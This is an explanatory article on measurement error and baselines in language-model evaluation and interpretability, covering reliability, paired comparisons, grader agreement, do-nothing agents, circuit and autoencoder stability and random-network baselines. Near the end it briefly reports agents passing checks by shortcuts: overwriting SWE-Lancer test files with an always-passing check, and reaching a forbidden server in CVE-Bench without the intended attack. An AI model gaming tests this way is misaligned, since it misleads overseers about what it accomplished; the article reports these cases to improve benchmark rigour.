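Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability by giving the same test-takers two equivalent versions of a test. If the errors on the two versions are independent, the two sets of scores have only the true score in common, and the correlation between those sets equals the reliability.

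At a reliability of 0.5, signal and noise have the same variance, and at 0.7 the signal variance is 2.3 times the noise variance. Textbooks often treat 0.7 as acceptable and 0.9 as good enough for interpreting small differences, but these thresholds are conventions. The typical error in a single score is the standard deviation of the observed scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error is 5.5 points at a reliability of 0.7 and still 3.2 points at 0.9.

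Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. Suppose a benchmark has a typical error of 2 points, so its error variance is 4. Across models of all sizes, true scores might have a standard deviation of 15 points and a variance of 225, which gives a reliability of 225/229, or 0.98. Among the ten best models, true scores might have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, and the reliability drops to 2.25/6.25, or 0.36, even though the questions and the error are the same. A leaderboard can therefore separate weak models from strong ones very well and still rank the top ten unreliably.

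### Longer tests and weaker correlations

Adding questions makes a test more reliable. If a test becomes n times as long, the true part of the total score also becomes n times as large, so its variance grows n² times. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only n times. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the resulting formula in 1910:

new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

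Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.6 raises its reliability to 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take a test six times as long as the original. The formula assumes that the new questions are as good as the old ones and that their errors are independent, so it doesn't apply to errors that all the questions share, such as those caused by a badly worded instruction at the top of the test.

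Unreliable tests also make correlations look weaker than they are, an effect that psychologists call *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the square root of the product is 0.648, so they would be expected to correlate at only about 0.65 even if they measured exactly the same attribute. If their observed correlation is 0.6, the estimated true correlation is 0.6/0.648, or 0.93. A researcher who didn't make this correction might conclude that the benchmarks measure rather different things. The correction needs good estimates of both reliabilities. If the estimates are too low, the corrected correlation comes out too high and can even exceed 1.

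### Is one model better than another?

A reliability coefficient describes a whole group of scores. To compare two particular models, researchers usually work with the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a model that answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, it is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 66% to 74%. This calculation treats the 500 questions as a random sample from a larger population of similar questions.

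Suppose a second model scores 67.6%. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be 2.9 points. But they answered the same questions, so a researcher can make a *paired comparison*, which looks at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Imagine that there are 60 of these, and that the first model got 36 of them right and the second got 24. The gap is 12/500, or 2.4 points, and its standard error is

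√((0.072 + 0.048 − 0.024²) / 500) = 0.015, or 1.5 points,

where 0.072 and 0.048 are the shares of all questions that only the first or only the second model got right. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 5.4 points, so the data do not establish that the first model is better. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 36 to 24 about 15% of the time.

Pairing cut the standard error roughly in half because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In this example that would be 2 points, the paired standard error for two models that disagree on about 105 questions. The models in the example disagree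 on fewer questions than that, so they are more alike than most pairs.

A related calculation gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true gap that a benchmark can reliably detect. Researchers often want an 80% chance of finding a real difference, called 80% *power*. This requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach the usual threshold for significance plus 0.84 so that four in five repetitions get past it. In the example, that is 4.3 points. If the true gap were 2.4 points, a comparison on 500 questions would detect it only about a third of the time, and an 80% chance would take around 1,600 questions. Failing to find a difference on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

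This assumes that the questions are independent. A reading test might have 100 passages with five questions each, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. This clustering multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions per passage and r is the correlation between results on the same passage. If r is 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large, and the standard error of the 70% score rises from 2 to 3 points. The 500 questions then measure the score only as precisely as 227 independent ones would.

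Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* brought these methods together for language models, though statisticians had known them for decades. The 2025 talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* presents Miller's formulas as correct but narrow. It recommends generalised linear models, which can handle nearly all variations of the problem in one framework.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, take that approach for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on exactly these questions) from *generalised accuracy* (performance on all questions like them). The interval for generalised accuracy is wider because it includes the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark. Some pairs of models differ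 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Researchers who report only one interval should say which accuracy it describes.

### Running the same test again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Wang calls the resulting variation *prediction noise* and the variation from the choice of questions *data noise*. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

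Prediction noise is large for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It combined each model with two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points reported from a single run may therefore be due entirely to chance.

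Setting the *temperature* to zero should remove the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely next word, but the standard deviation between runs was no lower, and in some cases it was higher. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. These grow as the agent continues, and the runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text.

DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on average on the R2E-Gym scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard formula for 500 tasks gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. Since 1.5² is about half of 2.1², roughly half of the variance in a single score came from differences between runs and the other half from the choice of tasks. Averaging many runs would remove only the first half.

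The agent was also inconsistent on individual tasks, which the average doesn't show. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of the model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.28 on a 100-point index with a standard deviation of only 0.94, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, the same model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 in three runs that started from an identical state. An index can therefore be stable enough to compare models but useless for predicting whether an agent will complete a particular task.

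When prediction noise dominates, averaging several answers per question makes comparisons much more sensitive. Wang calculates this effect for typical pairs of models that get about half the questions right on HumanEval, a 164-question programming test.

| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
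| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column shows how large an observed gap must be to reach statistical significance. A true gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time, so the minimum detectable effects are about 1.4 times as large.

The average across many answers is not always the score that matters. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other with a 90% chance. If each model gave its most common answer out of many, both would score 100%.

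### Dividing the error among its sources

Classical test theory combines every kind of error into one term. *Generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, separates the error by the conditions of measurement, or *facets*, that produce it. For a benchmark, these may include the questions, the prompt wording, the run and the grader. Researchers first vary the facets to estimate how much variance each contributes, then use those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

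Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated data, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not findings about real graders. In the simulation, three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English. Each model uses four wordings of the same instructions and grades every request five times with each wording. When one model repeats its grading with one wording, agreement between runs is 0.91 to 0.94, which looks excellent.

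The variance of the requests' true scores is 1.089. Four kinds of error change the order of the requests:

error variance = 0.052/prompts + 0.154/models + 0.072/(prompts × models) + 0.108/(prompts × models × runs)

The largest error term, 0.154, reflects disagreement between the models about which requests are better. With one prompt, one model and one run, the error variance is 0.386 and the reliability is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Agreement between runs is higher because preferences specific to one model recur every time it grades, so comparing its runs counts them as signal.

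Five runs raise the reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, because they shrink only the last term. Using two prompts with each of two models raises it to 0.88 with just four gradings per request. If the researcher cares about the level of the marks as well as their order, differences in strictness also count as errors, and the reliability of a single grading drops to 0.67.

Reliability also depends on how far the researcher wants to generalise. A design with four prompts, three models and one run has a reliability of 0.93 if the three models represent all competent graders, and 0.98 if the claim is only about scores from these three models.

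*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to several real benchmarks. The table gives each source's share of the variance in the average score for two of them. One is AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded the study. Three model graders judged whether 141 answers were safe. The other is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no grader.

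| Source | AILuminate | MMLU | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders, including their interactions with questions and prompts | 73% | none used | Average several different graders |
| Questions | 21% | 80% | Add questions |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% | 3% | Average several wordings |
| Repeated runs | under 0.5% | under 1% | Repeat the test |

Most of the remaining variance on MMLU came from differences between the tested models. On AILuminate, using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as using one prompt and one grader, and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

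These shares are uncertain because three graders are a small sample of all possible graders. In Kishore's simulation, the 95% interval for the variance between three models ran from 0.02 to 4.1. When Messing left out each grader in turn, the graders' share of the variance stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single grader was responsible for the result.

The small share for prompts also depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that did not ask for a letter as the answer, because many responses to it were cut off before the model gave one. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 3% to 70%.

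Wang found large gains from repeated answers and Messing found almost none, but they measured different things. Messing estimated a single average score, where the choice of easy or hard questions matters most. Wang compared two models on the same questions, so much of the difference in difficulty cancelled out, and most of the remaining noise was prediction noise. The best use of a budget therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to score one model or compare two.

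Leaving out a source of error does more damage as a benchmark grows. Messing used models to grade matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With one grader, one prompt and 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval contained the average across all graders and prompts only 78% of the time, rather than 95%. Adding matches had narrowed the interval, but it was still centred on the result from one grader and one prompt.

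Developers can also exploit the noise. If a company tests 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best score, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, some of that score will be luck. Messing estimates that, on this sample of matches, publishing only the best score adds an average of 56 points on the site's Elo rating scale with one grader and one prompt, and 32 points with three graders and five prompts.

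Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work on a command line, shows how much a leaderboard depends on which sources of variation its intervals include. The published intervals include only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and the *harness* (another name for the agent's scaffold), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

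### Agreement between graders

Researchers often report how often two graders agree, but the percentage can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had flagged answers at random, they would still have agreed on 82, because both pass most answers. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement:

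kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, well below the raw agreement of 90%. On AILuminate, the 94% share of "safe" verdicts would inflate raw agreement in the same way.

Other measures suit other kinds of marks. *Weighted kappa* counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of graders and with missing marks. The *intraclass correlation* compares the variance between answers with the total variance, much as reliability does. An ordinary correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, so two graders' marks can correlate perfectly even if one grader always gives a point less.

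Human raters also differ in strictness. For *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on teaching second languages, practitioners rated the quality of the test items, and 27 to 33% of the variance in their ratings came from differences in how strict the raters were. The remaining 67 to 73% combines real differences in quality with random error, and the analysis did not separate them. The paper therefore goes too far when it takes this remainder as evidence that the raters recognised the same underlying quality.

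Noise in the ratings limits how strongly model graders' scores can correlate with people's, an effect called attenuation. In Kishore's simulation, the average of three human raters had a reliability of 0.87 and the combined model grader 0.93, so the two could be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.90. They correlated at 0.88, close to that limit, even though Kishore had deliberately made the model graders favor long answers, adding 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Neither the reliability coefficients nor the measures of agreement revealed this bias. All the model graders shared it, so it counted as part of the true score.

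### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit has no percentage score, but researchers can still ask whether they would have found the same one with other, equally suitable data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) asked this about a popular family of methods that give every connection in a model an importance score, average the scores over many examples and keep the most important connections. The tasks were choosing the right name in a short story, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a sentence with a later year, and the models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

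The instability starts with differences between individual examples. In GPT-2 small, the researchers calculated the exact effect of each connection by patching it, and the standard deviation of the effect across examples was often about half the mean. Most studies use a faster approximation because exact patching takes too long on large models. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when the researchers used that approximation.

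Averaging reduces this noise, but applying a cut-off can magnify what is left. The circuit includes only connections whose average is above the cut-off, so a tiny change in the averages can replace a connection just above it with one just below.

To measure the effect, Méloux and colleagues used the *bootstrap*, which simulates new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They created 100 datasets this way and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared the circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each would score about that if they shared 14.

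Newly generated examples gave a higher average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. The researchers conclude that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust than the bootstrap result suggests. But the averages are not fully comparable because the verb task had no paraphrased version.

The choice of method mattered even more. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10, and the two circuits shared only 3. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%. A test of whether a circuit works would therefore not have shown which one to believe, or whether the model has a single circuit for the task.

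Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 under the bootstrap as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. This number is a convention, like 0.7 for reliability. The index also counts every connection equally, so a circuit could score low even if its most important connections are stable and only the minor ones change. The study covers one family of methods and three simple tasks, but other methods that average noisy scores and then apply a cut-off could also give unstable results.

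### Features that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders start their training from random numbers, which a *seed* determines. If the features they find are really the model's own, changing the seed should hardly change them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the *cosine similarity* between the two (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that write it back.

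The share of features in common was 42% for the small model Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design, which penalises total feature activation instead of fixing how many features can be active, was more stable. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

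Many of the unshared features still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately which texts would activate it. The closest match in the other autoencoder was unrelated to court cases. A clear description therefore doesn't show that a feature would appear in another autoencoder.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined what the unstable features do. Across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a feature from one reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. This overlap is much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller, at about 16,000 features, and a match required only similar writing weights. Most features reappeared either in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

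The unstable features mattered much less. Removing them barely affected how well the autoencoder reproduced the model's activations or how well the model then predicted the next word. This was true even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often. Unstable features also responded more often to superficial patterns, such as punctuation or word fragments.

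The individual features changed, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time, just as two grids drawn on a map at different angles can cover the same ground without sharing any lines. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered the region those features spanned but not the features themselves. So for the unstable part of a dictionary, a claim about the region is better supported than a claim that any one direction in it is a unit the model uses.

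## Baseline separation: is the score higher than nothing would give?

A pupil who guesses every answer on a long test with four options per question will score about 25%, and about 25% again on the next such test. The score is repeatable but is not evidence of knowledge. To learn how much of a score depends on the attribute they want to measure, researchers repeat the procedure where that attribute is absent, then report the difference between the two scores with a confidence interval.

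The baseline has to go through every step of the procedure. If a researcher trains a probe on each of a model's twelve layers and reports the best result, the baseline should also be the best of twelve results, because the highest of several chance scores is higher than a typical one.

### Correcting for chance

When the baseline is blind guessing, a simple formula puts the score on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect:

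corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right on average. A model that answers 40% correctly is 15 points above that, out of a possible 75, so its chance-corrected score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. Cohen's kappa applies the same correction to the rate of agreement between two raters.

The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to some share of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its score is the share it knows plus chance times the remainder, and solving for the share it knows gives the formula. In the example, the model knows the answers to 20% of the questions and gets another 20% right by guessing on the other 80%.

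Real test-takers often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, scores 50%. Its corrected score is 0.33, although it doesn't know any answer outright. The corrected score is therefore safer to read as a position between chance and perfection than as the share of answers a model knows.

The correction also widens the interval around a score. On 200 questions, a score of 40% has a 95% interval from 33% to 47%, which becomes 0.11 to 0.29 after correction. This model does better than chance, though perhaps only slightly. On 30 questions, the uncorrected interval would run from 22% to 58%, so guessing alone could explain the score.

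Chance is too low a baseline when one answer is much more common than the others. On the safety test AILuminate, 94% of the graders' verdicts were "safe", so a new grader that marked every answer "safe" would agree with the graders 94% of the time. If a new grader agreed 97% of the time, its corrected score against this baseline would be (0.97 − 0.94)/(1 − 0.94), or 0.50.

### Choosing a baseline

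A result can beat one baseline and fail to beat another. Film reviews contain words like "awful" and "superb", so a probe that predicts sentiment from a model's activations will usually beat guessing, but so would a program that only counts such words. Whether the probe's accuracy is impressive depends on what the researcher wants to claim about the model.

| Baseline | How researchers obtain it | What a score above it supports |
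|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate what blind guessing would score | Luck alone does not explain the score |
| Majority answer | Give the most common answer every time | The answers depend on the questions |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the correct answers at random, then train and test again | The inputs carry information about the labels, and the procedure is not creating the result by itself |
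| Untrained network | Apply the same method to the same architecture with random weights | Training added something to what was already in the input |
| Simple rival method | Use a cheap alternative, such as counting words | The more elaborate method is worth having |
| Human performance | Give people the same test | The model does better than those people under those conditions |

A baseline can also be too high to be useful. In Qwen2.5-7B, random directions scored so high that a real effect could hardly have raised the score further.

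Human performance differs from the other baselines because people usually have the attribute being measured. Their scores help readers interpret a result but do not give a zero point, and they depend heavily on who takes the test. On GPQA, a science benchmark that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, experts in each question's field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access. A model that scored 50% would be well above the non-experts and well below the experts. After correcting for guessing among four options, the scores are 0.53 for the experts, 0.33 for the model and 0.12 for the non-experts, who are not far above chance.

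### Agents that do nothing

Benchmarks for agents can have a high floor, even though tasks such as rebooking a flight can't be completed by guessing a letter, as a multiple-choice question can. τ-bench (tau-bench) tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent can look up records and change them. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one and, for some tasks, also checks that the agent's replies contain specific text.

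Some of the requests break the company's rules. If a customer asks to change a ticket that cannot be changed, the correct result is an unchanged database, and an agent that quits immediately also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran such an agent. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on the model GPT-4o. Another trivial agent, which answered every request by printing the whole database, passed 9.6% of the shop tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because it also satisfied some of the checks for required text.

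Repeating the test does not expose the problem. τ-bench also reports a consistency measure called pass^k, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. An ordinary agent's score falls as k increases, but the agent that does nothing stays at 38% because it behaves identically every time.

Applying the chance correction here would be misleading. It gives the GPT-4o agent a score of about −0.05, as if the agent had no ability. The formula assumes that a test-taker passes every task that can be passed by doing nothing, but an agent can fail such a task by changing a ticket it should have left alone. The GPT-4o agent may have failed some of these tasks while solving others that required action. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 could be passed by doing nothing, so reporting results separately for those 19 and the other 31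 would be more informative than subtracting 38%.

Newer results on the same tasks are not far above the floor. *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University, lists nine agents with scores from 32.0% to 58.8%, two of them below the 38% floor. According to the leaderboard's page *Benchmark*, 24 of the 50 tasks also have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous descriptions.

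Princeton also runs a cleaned version without those 24 tasks, and its *Benchmark* page lists the reasons for removing them. Nine agents in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scored from 44.6% to 83.1%. These scores are higher, but the old floor of 38% doesn't apply to them. The cleaning could have removed all, some or none of the 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. Without running that agent on the remaining 26 tasks, we know only that it would score between 0% and 73%.

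According to systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark's maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 as τ³-bench and now mark the original as outdated. Correct answer keys may not remove the floor, though, because an unchanged database is still the right result when the agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues recommend target results too complex to reach by a trivial action. For a refusal, the program could also check that the agent looked up the ticket and gave the customer the right reason.

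Zhu and colleagues also recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents. Of the ten agent benchmarks they assessed, six included human scores, but only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included anything like a trivial baseline, a search engine. Some newer test software makes such comparisons easier. For example, the code that UK Government BEIS publishes for running τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, can deny the agent access to the knowledge base. Comparing scores with and without access shows how much of an agent's success depends on the documents. The do-nothing agent's score shows how much of the benchmark can be passed without taking any action.

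A suspiciously high pass rate can reveal a similar fault even without a trivial agent. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack, which required making a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach that server over the shared network without attacking the website. Success rates fell by 10% when the researchers closed this route.

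The floor differs from the highest score that cheating can produce. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files with a check that always passes. Subtracting 100% from every agent's score would make no sense, because an agent gets that score only if it finds and uses the trick. The appropriate response is to fix the benchmark and check earlier runs for signs of tampering.

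### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to be related to the photographs' emotional content. The analyses produced these false positives because they tested each of the many thousands of small volumes in a brain scan separately. With 50,000 tests and a threshold of 0.001, about 50 would pass by luck. Making the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests removes nearly all such results.

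*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) repeats the demonstration with a language model. The researchers took BERT, Google's 2018 model, and set all its weights to random values, so it had learned nothing about language. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The researchers expect that correcting for the number of tests would remove them, as it did with the salmon.

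A probe on the same random network was harder to dismiss because it predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen, which multiple testing does not explain. Random layers scramble their input but preserve some of the information in it, so a probe can still pick up traces of the words. The probe's accuracy is real, but it cannot be a result of training the network.

The researchers therefore use random networks as the baseline. They apply the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, and count how many copies score at least as high as the trained network:

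p-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05, but only if none of them scores as high as the trained network.

They tried this on three properties, including sentiment and part of speech. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks, though the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers stayed above the random baseline.

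The third property was location. Interpretability researchers had found that a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations for their names, and had discussed this as a sign that models build an internal map of the world. Here the random copies of the model, Pythia-160M, kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this dropped to about 38%. It stayed slightly higher with the trained layers, and by the end of the network the gap between trained and random layers was about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers therefore added information about location, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

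The comparison kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, so it tested whether those layers contributed. Testing whether training contributed anything at all, including through the embeddings, would have required a fully random network.

Because the probe did not beat the random-network baseline, its accuracy is not good evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment. BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, and an application that only needs to detect it could still use the probe. The upward trend in the later layers could reflect a small real difference between the trained and random networks.

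### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, in which they kept the trained network but replaced the real task with a meaningless one. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same every time the word appeared. "Dog" might always have label 7 and "run" label 3. The network could not have learned these labels in advance, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label.

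A control task has a pattern that a powerful probe can learn, and how well the probe learns it measures the probe's capacity to memorise. Shuffling the labels separately for each example removes any such pattern, because "dog" can get a different label each time it appears, which leaves nothing to learn that would help on new sentences.

Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

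selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If two probes both reach 95% on the real task, but one scores 93% on the control task and the other 70%, their selectivities are 2 and 25 points. The second probe's success is better evidence about the network, because that probe is much worse at memorising arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes had similar accuracy to more powerful ones but much higher selectivity.

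Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. Other researchers suggested weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that researchers never settled this debate and show that it returns in a method meant to improve on probes.

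### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A probe cannot show whether a network uses the information the probe finds, so many researchers have turned to interventions. One such method, *causal abstraction*, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one task that Sutter and colleagues studied, the network receives two pairs of items and must determine whether both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

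To test whether a network does this, a researcher takes the part of the activation that should encode whether the first pair matches, and patches it from a run where the pair matches into a run where it doesn't. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should change exactly as the algorithm's would after the same swap. The share of swaps for which this happens is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

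The value is rarely stored in a few neurons, so the researcher needs an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. One block of these coordinates should hold the value. The researcher swaps that block and converts the result back. Training adjusts the map to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, which are roughly rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

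Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
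- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce. Roughly, it works because each input produces unique activations. A sufficiently complex map can therefore work much like a lookup table, using the activations to identify the inputs involved and sending the activation to a point that gives the required output. A perfect score would then be possible even if the network works nothing like the algorithm.

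The first four conditions are fairly mild for language models, although the third can fail in some architectures. The fifth excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments rather than the theorem. In one experiment, models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a complex map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, including before training.

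With that map, trained and untrained networks score practically the same, so a perfect score is no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm. A linear map came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, so its score can provide some evidence. But restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network stores the information linearly, which may be wrong. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate on the task than the model was, which suggests that even this map had learned some of the task.

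The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. For the four-item task, one algorithm stayed near 50% with every map the researchers tried, probably because the maps were too small. In the sentence task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new, which revealed memorisation that an ordinary held-out test had missed. Using an untrained network and new names together is a stronger check than using either alone, because a map might pass one of them for the wrong reason.

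### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. Researchers judge them by how closely they reproduce a model's activations and how sensible their features look, but neither measure directly shows that these are the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested these measures in two ways.

They started with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. The autoencoders also had 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data. The researchers measured how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations using *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation.

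When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% or more of the variance but found almost none of the true features. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, and it found 99.9% of the true features. This result is a positive control because it shows that the data contained enough information to recover them.

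In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A rare feature contributes little to the total error, so an autoencoder can fail to represent it and still reproduce most activations well. This data did not include the tendency of real features to occur together, but TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

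For real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by preventing part of the autoencoder from learning. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which decides when each feature is active, and a *decoder*, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reproduced activation. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps random directions throughout training.
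- The *frozen encoder* keeps random detection weights, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on three measures besides explained variance. For interpretability, one language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. For sparse probing, a classifier used a single feature to detect a concept, such as whether a review was positive. For causal editing, they changed features to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

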